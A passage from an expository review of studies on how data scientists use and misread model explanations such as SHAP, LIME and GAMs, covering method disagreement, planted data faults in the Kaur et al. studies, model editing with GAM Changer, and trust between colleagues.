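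Some teams compare models using a single number. An organization in Bhatt and colleagues' study built models to detect violent and adult images. Its quality assurance team calculated the smallest change that would let an image escape detection, then averaged this over a random sample of test images. A higher average meant the model was harder to evade, and the team used it to compare candidate models and successive versions. The average gives a clear ranking on one property, but it doesn't show which images the models would classify differently.

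### Tracing a fault to its cause

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had particular trouble with root cause analysis, which means tracing a model's bad output to its cause. Most wanted better tools for understanding how neural networks reach their predictions, and one specifically asked for help with root causes. The task gets harder after deployment because the fault may lie in the surrounding software rather than the model.

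A lead data scientist at a software company described asking a colleague to look over all of a model's parameters before connecting it to the company's systems. She replied that the previous ones would do. When a problem followed, the data scientist could not tell whether the model was at fault. The "grueling part" was working out which side had the problem and then finding the right people to fix it. Checking a suspicion can also be slow. A data engineer at a bank said that rerunning a model on two years of historical data took a lot of computation and could take several days.

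Feature attributions can only narrow the search for the cause of a bad prediction. Suppose a change in a bank's software means that incomes now arrive in thousands, so 40,000 becomes 40 and the loan model predicts a high risk. SHAP would correctly attribute the prediction to the low income value. But SHAP doesn't check whether its inputs are right, so somebody would still have to compare them with the original records to find the error.

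A more promising use of explanations is to help engineers decide which drifting features to look at first. One organization told Bhatt and colleagues that it could already measure how far each feature had drifted from its pattern in the training data. It wanted to combine this with how much each feature affected the model, so that engineers could start with features that had drifted and had a large effect.

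Other complaints were about the software. Hong and colleagues heard that methods from academic research often lacked robust software, that tools were hard to fit into existing systems, and that some could not handle large datasets. A doctor who built hospital models said software engineers first wanted to know how to test a model and keep checking that it worked, and that this was where the tools "really really fall short".

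### Who uses deployed explanations

Much of the research on explanations is motivated by people affected by a model's decisions, such as loan applicants. To learn who was actually using explanations, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organizations. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explainability tools, and they described what they needed. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organizations, described how their organizations had used explanations.

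In the second group, machine learning engineers and research scientists were the most common users of explanations, and they mostly used them to check models before deployment. Domain experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the next most common. Bhatt and colleagues list eight selected uses. Engineers were the audience for five, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators were the audience for one each. Six of the eight uses involved feature attribution, and Shapley values were the most common form.

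Organizations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the people affected. Explanations often differed from what domain experts believed, partly because models had learned correlations with no causal basis. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some explanations risked revealing private training data. One organization that worked with lenders had risk analysts review Shapley values before launch to check that the model used the same features a human would. It hoped to show explanations to end users eventually but had not yet done so.

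This finding is stronger for applicants and customers than for staff who act on a model's output. Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as somebody who uses a model's output or makes a decision based on it. This seems to include loan officers, who were receiving explanations but whom they count as domain experts. The sample also leaned towards technical and senior people. About half of the second group were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Most of the organizations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the typical organization.

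### When methods disagree

A developer who doubts one explanation can run a second method, but the two may conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024, first posted in 2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

The interviewees had several things in mind when they spoke of disagreement. Two methods might pick out different top features, put them in a different order, or differ on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. They might also differ about the relative importance of two features that somebody particularly cared about, such as salary and credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares each method's k most important features:

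feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For example, suppose two methods explain the same prediction from a loan model with four features.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | Income |
| 2 | Debt | Postcode |
| 3 | Age | Debt |
| 4 | Postcode | Age |

Suppose also that both methods show income lowering the predicted risk and debt raising it. The first four measures in the next table use only the top three features, and the last two use all four.

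| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists (income and debt) | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same rank (income) | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same direction (income and debt) | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same rank and direction (income) | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same relative order | 4/6 |
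| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole ranking, from −1 to 1 | 0.4 |

If Method B instead showed debt lowering the risk, sign agreement would fall to 1/3, while feature agreement would stay at 2/3. A developer deciding what to tell a refused applicant would probably care more about whether debt raised or lowered the risk than about whether it ranked second or third.

Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75, so the two methods disagree on all six measures. But these thresholds don't account for the number of features. With only four features, any two top-three lists share at least two, so feature agreement can't be lower than 2/3. If the model had 40 features, sharing two of the top three would be a fairly close match.

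Krishna and colleagues then used four datasets to compare six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants using seven features. On a neural network for this data, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat better, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because any two top-five lists from seven features must share at least three, and lists drawn at random would have an average feature agreement of about 0.71.

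The methods disagreed more on a model that classified news articles. When Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. How much the methods disagree therefore depends heavily on the type of data and on how a method divides it up.

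When two methods disagree, neither is necessarily wrong. Krishna and colleagues point to follow-up work by Han and others, which found that these methods all use a simpler model to approximate the original near a single case. The methods differ in how they define "near" and how they measure the quality of the approximation, so they can accurately describe slightly different things about the model. A developer who knows which of these matters has a principled reason to prefer one method.

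### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Practitioners rarely chose this way. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants. Thirteen were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, 12 worked in industry, and 12 of the 25 had also been interviewed. For each pair, participants could choose either explanation or say that it depended.

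When explanations conflicted, participants chose SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it appeared, while the least popular method, one of the gradient methods, managed only 7 per cent. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer (33 per cent).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32 per cent).
- LIME and SHAP were better suited to data in tables (23 per cent).

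Choosing between explanations by intuition is especially a problem when developers are looking for faults. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier, which pointed to words such as "Posting", was valuable because it was surprising. If a second explanation had highlighted religious words, a developer could have preferred it because it made more sense, and missed the fault. The surprising explanation may be wrong, but the developer can only find out by investigating it.

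Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners about their everyday work. Of the 19 who answered, 14 had encountered disagreements between explanation methods, and three of the other five said they had not really paid attention to the issue. Seven of the 14 resolved disagreements with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way of resolving them, and only two suggested using a metric such as fidelity, which measures how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. The sample is too small to estimate how common each habit is, but the answers suggest that relying on more than one method often leaves people with a conflict they can't resolve.

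Faithfulness metrics may not give developers a clear choice between feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares several metrics for judging whether a feature attribution is faithful to a model that classifies tabular data, and reports that they disagree. A developer who uses a metric to choose between methods therefore has to decide which metric to use first.

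### Obstacles to adopting new methods

Difficulties arise from how people adopt the methods at work as well as from the methods themselves. *From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical problems, which came from three sources.

Practitioners need a specific question before they have a basis for choosing an interpretability method. They may begin with a vague worry, such as a classifier that seems to handle complaints badly, and have to turn it into one that a method can answer. "Which words push this message towards the wrong label?" calls for feature attribution, while "Which training examples led the model to make this error?" calls for something like influence functions.

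The second obstacle was that the work is social, since investigating a model usually involves several people. The third was that the different functions of the organization had no standard practice. If one team records its checks in a notebook and another uses a dashboard, for instance, neither can easily repeat or build on the other's work. Better algorithms alone would not remove either obstacle.

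Ashtari and colleagues then showed seven practitioners early design probes, which are rough versions of possible tools used to draw out people's reactions and needs. The researchers found that even practitioners who considered themselves experts were "perpetual intermediates", a term interaction designers have long used for people who get past the beginner's stage with a product but never fully master it. They concluded that such practitioners could benefit from regular teaching within their everyday tools, however much experience they already had with models or interpretability methods.

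This seems plausible, because a practitioner can know one method well without knowing which method suits a new problem, and both models and methods keep changing. But seven people at one company are a narrow basis for a claim about experts in general. Three of the researchers had also helped create the Language Interpretability Tool, a program for analysing language models, so they had a professional interest in helping people learn such tools. Teaching would also do little to fix unstable results or conflicting explanations, which trouble even people who understand the methods well.

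### Practice in 2026

Recent evidence suggests that some of these complaints persist. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists explore data about *Titanic* passengers, each working in a notebook with a trained model and a set of SHAP plots. The researchers classed 12 participants as experts and 11 as novices, based on an AI literacy test and what participants said about their experience.

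The experts mostly used SHAP to check ideas they already had. They looked closely at a few plots, skimmed the rest and often wrote their own code to confirm a result. One said it would be simpler to plot the distribution of ages than to look at SHAP values for age. Novices tended to start from the SHAP plots and use them to guide their exploration.

The experts also preferred displays that let them make their own comparisons. They liked partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature, and counterfactual tables, which they used to compare passengers who survived with those who did not. They were suspicious of simple bar charts of feature importance.

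The experts' main complaint about SHAP, which Hong and colleagues had also heard several years earlier, was that the method itself was hard to understand. Some experts could not work out how SHAP calculated its values, even after reading a tutorial. One was unsure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, when it is the feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the base value. The experts may have had less experience than many senior practitioners, since all the participants were between 21 and 30.

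The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had similar results. Of those surveyed, 47.1 per cent had chosen a method because it was popular, and 44.1 per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Another 14.7 per cent had not checked their explanations but assumed they were correct because they matched expectations. Fitting the methods into an existing workflow or system was a problem for 38.2 per cent, and 29.4 per cent had difficulty with the computing resources or data required. Few of the respondents worked in industry, which suggests that many researchers don't know how to check explanations either, and that the difficulty isn't only due to practitioners failing to keep up with research.

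It is less clear whether comparing models and tracing faults have become easier. Naqvi and colleagues used one model and a clean, familiar dataset, with no earlier version to compare and no surrounding software that could fail. Hong and colleagues' participants had found their tools most lacking when they had to compare model versions or trace faults that could come from the surrounding software.

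## Whether developers read explanations correctly

Developers can use explanations to check a model only if they read them correctly. A developer can accurately see that debt has the longest bar in a chart without understanding the model. To understand it, they would also need to know what the bar's length measures and what the model would do if an applicant's debts changed. Developers can also feel that they understand when they don't. Researchers therefore need to measure chart reading, understanding and confidence separately, using factual questions about the chart, requests to explain or predict what the model does, and self-ratings.

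A developer who reads the chart well and understands the model may still miss a fault in the data, because a chart can accurately describe a model that learned from bad records.

### Six planted problems

Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists to test whether people notice such faults. The researchers built six common problems from their earlier interviews into a task using 1994 US census data, and trained models on this data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants received a GAM and five received SHAP charts of a different model, along with a printed tutorial. The participants answered ten questions, six of them about the planted problems. The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing the problem.

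| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too little evidence for debugging | Improving the model using explanations of only 20 errors | 8 |
| Missing values | Some high earners' ages replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
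| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." treated as different | 1 |

Participants noticed 2.5 problems on average, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

The average overstates how well participants used the charts. They could see that data from 1994 was old without a chart, and the debugging question tested whether they recognized that they had too little information. The other four problems were faults in how the data was recorded or prepared. If all 11 participants had noticed all four faults, there would have been 44 detections, but there were only 11.

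Some of these faults have serious consequences. Recording education twice can make it look less important than it is, as with the duplicated debt column in the earlier loan example. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a harmless-looking feature perfectly tracks a sensitive one, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different scores when only one audit includes both features.

### The spike at age 38

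The missing-values problem shows that someone can read a chart accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. Data scientists often fill a gap in a column with the column's average. Kaur and colleagues imitated this by changing the age to 38 for 10 per cent of the high earners and none of the low earners, so being 38 became a sign of a high income.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 people in the data are really 38, and 270 of them are high earners. The researchers then recode 750 other high earners as 38. Suppose also that ages 37 and 39 each started with 900 people, including 270 high earners, and each lost 27 high earners to the recoding.

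| Recorded age | High earners before | Share before | High earners after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 270 of 900 | 30% | 243 of 873 | 28% |
| 38 | 270 of 900 | 30% | 1,020 of 1,650 | 62% |
| 39 | 270 of 900 | 30% | 243 of 873 | 28% |

A GAM would plot age as a curve on the log-odds scale, the natural logarithm of the ratio of high earners to low earners. If age were the only feature, the curve would be at about −0.95 for ages 37 and 39 and jump to 0.48 at 38. A SHAP plot, which shows each person as a dot, would have a column of dots at 38 well above those at neighbouring ages. For a new person who really was 38, the model would estimate a 62 per cent chance of a high income when the true figure was 30 per cent.

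One participant using the GAM saw that age 38 had the highest positive influence on income, and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant correctly read from the chart what the model had learned, but mistakenly treated it as evidence that 38-year-olds really do earn more. A jump between one birthday and the next should have raised doubts about the data.

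Another participant checked the SHAP chart against averages in the dataset. The two agreed, and the participant concluded "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7. But the averages came from the same altered records, so the comparison could only show that SHAP reflected the data. To find the error, the participant would have needed to count the people recorded at each age or ask how missing values had been filled in.

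### Relying on a tool too much or too little

Kaur and colleagues found that most participants relied too heavily on the interpretability tools. Some trusted them because they were popular and publicly available. One participant did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed the software displayed them for a good reason. Another trusted the GAM tool more because it showed a kind of chart they had never seen.

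Two participants, by contrast, used the tools too little. One complained that the GAM software offered a visualization without any interpretation. The other could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores, began to doubt it, and wanted to recheck every earlier answer. This participant had also noticed that the axes of different charts had different ranges. Many others missed this and so misjudged how much each feature contributed. Under-use can therefore result from reading a chart more carefully than others do.

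### A survey with scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues' survey of 197 people used the same data and models. It had four groups, in which 49 people saw real GAM charts, 51 saw scrambled GAM charts, 51 saw real SHAP charts and 46 saw scrambled SHAP charts. To scramble the charts, the researchers rearranged the feature names in those showing overall importance and single predictions, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. If people were judging what the charts showed, they should have doubted the scrambled versions more.

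| Outcome | GAM compared with SHAP | Scrambled compared with real |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four chart-reading questions | Higher with GAM | No difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | Higher with GAM | No difference |
| Cognitive load (mental effort) | Lower with GAM | No difference |
| Belief that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Belief that the model was reasonable | Lower with GAM, but only for scrambled charts | Lower with scrambled charts |
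| Belief that the model was ready to deploy | No difference | No difference |
| Stated suspicion of the data, model or tool | No difference | No difference |

Scrambling had a moderate to large effect on belief in the model. Judging by the published test statistic, it accounted for between 11 and 20 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. The range is wide because the statistic is printed with 101 degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, but 197 respondents in four groups would give 193.

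Kaur and colleagues also tested separately whether people could read a chart and whether they understood it. For one factual question, people had to name the third most important feature, which they could do by counting down a list of bars. They were then asked to describe what the axes represented, and the researchers coded their descriptions of the axis showing the score.

| Type of chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
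|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

People in the last column often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Participants may have repeated an axis title partly out of laziness, since the survey took 44 minutes on average, but those who confused a feature's score with a prediction misunderstood what the score meant.

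People who felt they understood the charts tended to answer more of the factual questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.49. Confidence was therefore a fair guide to whether someone could read the charts, although very few people could explain what the scores meant.

About two-thirds of respondents rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. Many relied on intuition or made up a story to fit the chart. One person who saw scrambled SHAP charts decided that a high-income prediction for a married, white, college-educated person in full-time work "makes actual sense". Respondents with more machine learning experience were less inclined to deploy the model and had less confidence in it, but the correlation with confidence was weak (−0.27). One person with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' saw no "red flags" in scrambled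 charts.

### Whether the results show over-trust

Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists "over-trust and misuse interpretability tools". They have strong evidence that many participants didn't know what the charts meant and missed faults. The evidence of over-trust is weaker. Over-trust implies that the tools made people more confident than they should have been, but no group worked without a tool, so participants might have found even fewer problems on their own. Self-reported trust in the tools also barely changed during the observation sessions, rising from 3.70 to 3.90.

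Kaur and colleagues suggest that some people were willing to deploy a model because they took the existence of charts as a sign that it was ready. The models' accuracy may also explain this willingness, since both classified about 90 per cent of test cases correctly and one respondent explicitly based their decision on performance figures. Scrambling the charts did not change the deployment ratings, so the charts' content seems to have had little influence on them. Testing whether having charts made a difference would require a group that saw the accuracy figures without any charts.

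Survey respondents also couldn't explore the data, so anyone curious about the spike couldn't investigate it. They saw only the results of common commands that participants in the observation study had run. Few people expressed suspicion, which makes it hard to detect a difference between groups. Some respondents may also have had doubts without writing them down.

The advantage of GAMs over SHAP is also hard to interpret because the two tools described different models. Computing SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too long, so Kaur and colleagues used SHAP to explain LightGBM, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, argue that SHAP explanations can generally be trusted on a dataset if a GAM can easily match the black-box model's accuracy. If it can't, the black box probably relies on combinations of features whose effects SHAP doesn't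 separate. The two models in the study were about equally accurate (0.907 for the GAM and 0.904 for LightGBM), so by this test SHAP was probably not badly misleading. However, Enouen and Liu's theory also shows that SHAP can't reveal when features are redundant, as the two education columns were.

The survey cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the chart design, because similar accuracy does not make the charts equally easy to read. Three of the researchers had also helped build the GAM tool. Random assignment prevents some kinds of bias, but not bias from the choice of questions and charts.

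### An experiment with a control group

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made the missing comparison between practitioners who had ready-made explanations and those who did not. The study randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and gave them a version of the same income data, including the error at age 38. The control group received a model without ready-made explanations, two groups received static GAM or SHAP charts, and two received interactive tools (Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool). All participants could use a notebook, and all answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

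| Average result | Control | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Time in minutes | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The control group answered more accurately than every group with a tool. The differences were large, at roughly one standard deviation, but with only five questions this amounts to less than one extra correct answer per person. The GAM group did not do better than the SHAP group by a statistically significant margin, so the advantage of GAMs in the earlier survey did not carry over to these harder questions.

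Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. With static charts, people quickly found something plausible and stopped. They found interactive tools burdensome and answered just as quickly, although the researchers had expected these tools to encourage more careful thought. The control group read more documentation and wrote more code.

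The control group did have some access to explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking features and a link to software for explaining single predictions. For one question, the hint contained the same chart that the other groups saw from the start. The experiment therefore compares people who were given explanations with people who had to find or assemble them. This comparison may be more useful for toolmakers, but it doesn't show that developers are better off without explanations.

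Hints may have helped the control group, which used about twice as many as the groups with static charts. But hints can't explain the whole gap, because people with interactive tools used at least as many and scored no better. The control group also had a different model, XGBoost, though its outputs matched those of LightGBM. The design of the questions is a more serious concern and may explain part of the gap. Each question included a wrong answer designed to look right to someone skimming the charts, and people without the charts were less likely to be misled by it.

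In this experiment, people who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), the reverse of the 2020 survey's result. The two results are compatible because the survey asked people to read values from charts, whereas the experiment asked them to draw conclusions about the data and model. The control group was also more accurate and less confident than the other groups, which could produce a negative correlation overall even if more confident people were more accurate within each group.

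### Plausible stories and experience

Before running this experiment, Kaur had proposed a theory that could explain why people accept a plausible reading. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue that interpretability research has concentrated on improving the explanation and should focus on the person who receives it. They draw on the organizational theorist Karl Weick's account of sensemaking, which describes how people turn a confusing situation into one they can act on. Weick holds that people look for a story plausible enough to let them continue, even if it is not the most accurate one. The participant who saw the spike at 38 and said it made sense fits this description. The theory suggests that a clearer chart may not help someone who has no reason to question it.

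Experience doesn't reliably give people that reason. In the 2024 experiment, it had no clear effect on whether people satisficed, though those who had used interpretability tools for more hours were slightly less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on the chart. In the 2026 study by Naqvi and colleagues, 11 novices answered 80.9 per cent of ten questions correctly and 12 experts answered 74.2 per cent, while both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The gap is less than one question and could easily be due to chance in such small groups, but it gives no sign that experts read SHAP charts better.

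Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the model, and studying every chart probably helped them remember the details. Experts were more sceptical, but several made the opposite mistake from the participant who accepted the spike at 38. When a chart looked wrong, they blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Only two experts recognized that SHAP had helped to expose these problems.

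The *Titanic* task had no planted faults, so trusting SHAP carried little risk. The novices might have done much worse with the altered income data.

### Editing a model after reading its charts

Misreading a chart matters more if the developer can change the model directly. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing a GAM's curves. Users can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line or make it rise steadily. Because a GAM adds up separate curves, editing one leaves the others unchanged.

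A doctor on the research team used the tool on a sepsis model trained on records of 26,564 children. The curve for body temperature peaked at about 96°F. The doctor smoothed out the peak, knowing of no physiological reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F. The doctor also flattened a dip between 103°F and 104°F, which might have reflected delays in treatment, because a falsely low score could lead staff to underestimate how sick a child was.

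These edits seem sensible, but the case shows how easily people can misread such a model. Wang and colleagues describe the vertical axis as the risk of dying from sepsis, although the model was trained to predict whether a child received treatment for it. This matters because a dip in treatment calls for a different response from a dip in danger. They also justify the centre of the breathing-rate curve using the normal rate for adults, although the patients were children. Their explanation might still be right, but it resembles the plausible stories that Kaur and colleagues' participants told about income.

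As safeguards, GAM Changer shows how each edit affects the model's performance, overall and for particular groups, and which other features the affected people have in common. It also keeps a history, lets users undo changes and makes them confirm every edit before saving. Seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media found the tool easy to use and compatible with their work. Their approval is evidence of demand for such a tool, but it doesn't show that people using it make the right edits.

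Performance figures can mislead a developer who edits a model, as the spike at age 38 in the invented example shows. The developer could draw a straight line from 37 to 39, which would lower the predicted chance of a high income at 38 from 62 to 28 per cent, close to the true 30 per cent. Suppose the model uses only age and predicts a high income whenever the chance is above half. The edit changes its prediction for everyone recorded as 38 from a high income to a low one, and its accuracy for them falls from 62 to 38 per cent. Among people who really are 38, however, accuracy rises from 30 to 70 per cent. If the validation data has the same fault as the training data, the tool will show a drop in accuracy, and the developer may undo a good correction.

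## Interpretability and trust between colleagues

Most people who approve or use a model at work never examine it themselves. They see a few charts and listen to the developer, so they have to judge the developer as well as the model. People commonly call both judgements "trust", but evidence that supports one may not support the other.

### Trust in a model and trust in its makers

At a bank, for example, three people might each place a different kind of trust in a loan model or its developer.

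| Who trusts | What they trust | What would give them good reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model, because it did well in testing | Tests that a faulty model would have failed |
| A loan officer | The model, when its score settles a decision | Scores that have matched later repayments |
| A compliance officer | The developer, who reports that the model treats men and women alike | A record of competent work and of reporting problems |

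Trust in a developer is different from trust in a model. A compliance officer might think highly of the developer and still reject the model, and a loan officer might rely on the model's scores without knowing who produces them. Trust in a developer also lasts longer, because it carries over to whatever the developer builds next. Trust that extends to a whole team and its procedures is organizational trust.

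Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a person can trust a model only if something is at stake. The person believes that the model will keep to a "contract" and accepts the risk that it won't. A contract here is any definite expectation, such as that the model will not discriminate by race. Trust is warranted if it results from the model's ability to keep the contract. A researcher could test this by making the model better or worse and measuring whether people's trust changes. If a loan officer relies on the model's scores because the software looks professional, making the model worse won't reduce that trust, so it is unwarranted even if the model is good.

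The test Jacovi and colleagues use to define trust in AI also works for trust in people. The compliance officer's trust in the developer is warranted if careless work by the developer would reduce it.

### What developers gain from their colleagues' trust

Nearly all of Hong and colleagues' participants spoke of needing to trust a model. Many gained their own confidence by debugging it, which one consulting executive called "due diligence". But many also said that persuading other people often came first. A team's projects could stall if others in the organization did not trust the team or machine learning in general. One participant said that many colleagues were still "scared" to adopt black-box models.

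The principal data scientist in banking who had found LIME volatile gave the most detailed account. Several groups oversaw his work, including legal, compliance and fair lending staff, and he described winning their trust as "always kind of the biggest deal". He gave them plots and other information that they could pass to their superiors. As they became more comfortable, his team gained more freedom to choose types of model and faced fewer demands for monitoring.

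That freedom covered models the team had not yet built. Plots of existing models could not show that future ones would be sound, so the overseers must have come to trust the team itself. It is hard to tell whether they had good reason. The plots may have shown them that the team worked carefully, or they may simply have got used to the data scientist, who said the process "took time". Hong and colleagues did not interview the overseers. It would help to know whether the overseers ever used a plot to challenge a model, and how the team responded.

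Another participant, a research manager at a software company, found that trust made people on teams further from development, such as public relations, more willing to accept a model's limits. This is good if those teams then plan around the limits. For instance, a team that knows a robot's object detector fails in poor light can avoid promising customers that it works at night. But colleagues may also accept a limit merely by no longer objecting to it, which helps only the developer.

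A few participants implied that explanations sometimes mattered more as a sign of diligence than for their content. Colleagues and end users found it comforting that the team had included an explanation at all.

A design manager at a software company was more worried about trust that spreads from person to person. If enough people say "we can all trust this AI thing", he said, others are socially inclined to agree and build on top of it. The result is "layered assumptions on top of assumptions", until companies are building models that try to understand how people feel. If one person tests a model and four others approve it because a colleague already has, a sixth person who counts five supporters will overestimate how thoroughly it has been checked.

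### Two projects at one company

Interviews with developers give only one side of these relationships. In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) report an ethnographic study of a large US e-commerce and media company they call DeepNetwork. One of them worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, in a team of eight to eleven people. The researchers carried out more than 50 interviews and produced over 400 pages of field notes. The insider role made some things harder to learn, because business staff hesitated to criticize the data science team to one of its members and made polite remarks such as "your team did its best".

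In one project, two data scientists tried to predict which customers of a marketing subsidiary would cancel their paid services. Only about 30 per cent of the customers flagged by the better model cancelled, while a business analyst had expected 80 or 90 per cent. The team stopped labelling customers as likely or unlikely to leave and instead listed them by their probability of leaving. The director of data science said that this drew attention away from the 30 per cent figure. Team members also argued that human behaviour is very hard to predict and that some correct predictions were better than none.

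"Better than none" is a low standard. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time would be a great help if 5 per cent of all customers cancel, because a random list would be right only 5 per cent of the time, but it would add little if 25 per cent cancel.

Passi and Jackson describe a team that presented its results to two business analysts, along with a list of the most important features. Both analysts called the results useful within minutes. Nobody inspected any customer accounts during the hour-long meeting, and performance figures came up only once. The researchers found that the analysts had judged the results solely by the feature list, which included things the business already focused on.

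One analyst asked why a feature that the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be acting on it, which would make it less useful for predicting who would leave. This explanation may have been right, and the team could have tested it by checking whether the feature ranked higher in older data. Without a test, the list could not give the team a reason to doubt the model, because expected features were taken as support and the manager could explain away missing ones.

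The other project concerned people with poor credit histories who wanted car loans. A data scientist built a model to predict whether an applicant's credit score was above 500, the level at which lenders were likely to approve a loan. The company had credit scores for only about 100,000 of its million records, and they were recorded as ranges rather than exact numbers. Because the range from 476 to 525 included the cut-off, the data scientist deleted all the records in it. The model was right about 76 per cent of the people it placed above 500.

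The business team was unimpressed by this figure and wanted to know how the model reached its results. The data scientist had used a neural network and could explain the method in general, but not why the model made particular decisions. He thought this was "not that important". The director suggested that the business team trust the model provisionally and verify it in a pilot test, but the team did not trust it enough even for that.

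The analysts in the first project, by contrast, agreed to pilot a model whose predictions were right at most 30 per cent of the time. The two projects involved different tasks, businesses and people, so the comparison can't prove that the feature list caused the difference in trust. But it shows that colleagues' trust need not follow a model's measured performance.

The business team also had a good reason for caution that a feature list would not have revealed, because the 76 per cent figure excluded the people who were hardest to classify. If a fifth of the new applicants whom the model places above 500 came from the deleted range, and the model were right about only half of them, its overall figure would fall to about 71 per cent. A colleague would need a record of the data preparation to discover the exclusion. Passi and Jackson recommend that companies document decisions about data,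 choices of model and interim results, as well as code.

### Other sources of trust

At DeepNetwork, people settled doubts in several ways, including explanations and colleagues' knowledge of the business. The data scientist on the loan project noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month and suspected an error, because he assumed that people with such incomes would not need this type of loan. Two senior colleagues told him to leave the data alone because people with good salaries can still have debts or a past bankruptcy, so deleting those records would have removed real customers.

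Business staff sometimes assumed that results were correct because they trusted the person who had produced them, and they gave more weight to senior analysts and scientists. Data scientists were more inclined to trust a dataset from a business analyst than one from a data engineer. The marketing subsidiary's chief technology officer wanted to know which factors had influenced a result and how the team had worked, but was less interested in the exact algorithm. He said that understanding the process let him trust that "science was allowed to take its proper course".

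Trust in people often comes before there is a model to explain. Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists about their work with clients and found that it typically began with building trust before the project started. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports interviews by Hoffman and others that found people benefited from access to a system's developers and to practitioners they trusted. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, finds that explainability can help build trust but is not the only factor.

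### The argument from explanation to trust

None of this shows that explanations make trust more reasonable. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Colleagues cannot check a model directly.
2. An explanation gives them something to check against their own knowledge.
3. If the explanation passes that check, this is evidence that the model is sound.
4. Colleagues who make the check therefore have better-founded trust in the model.

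The argument is attractive because it gives colleagues an active role. The doctor or business analyst contributes knowledge the developer lacks and doesn't have to take the developer's word for everything.

### Checking outputs instead of explanations

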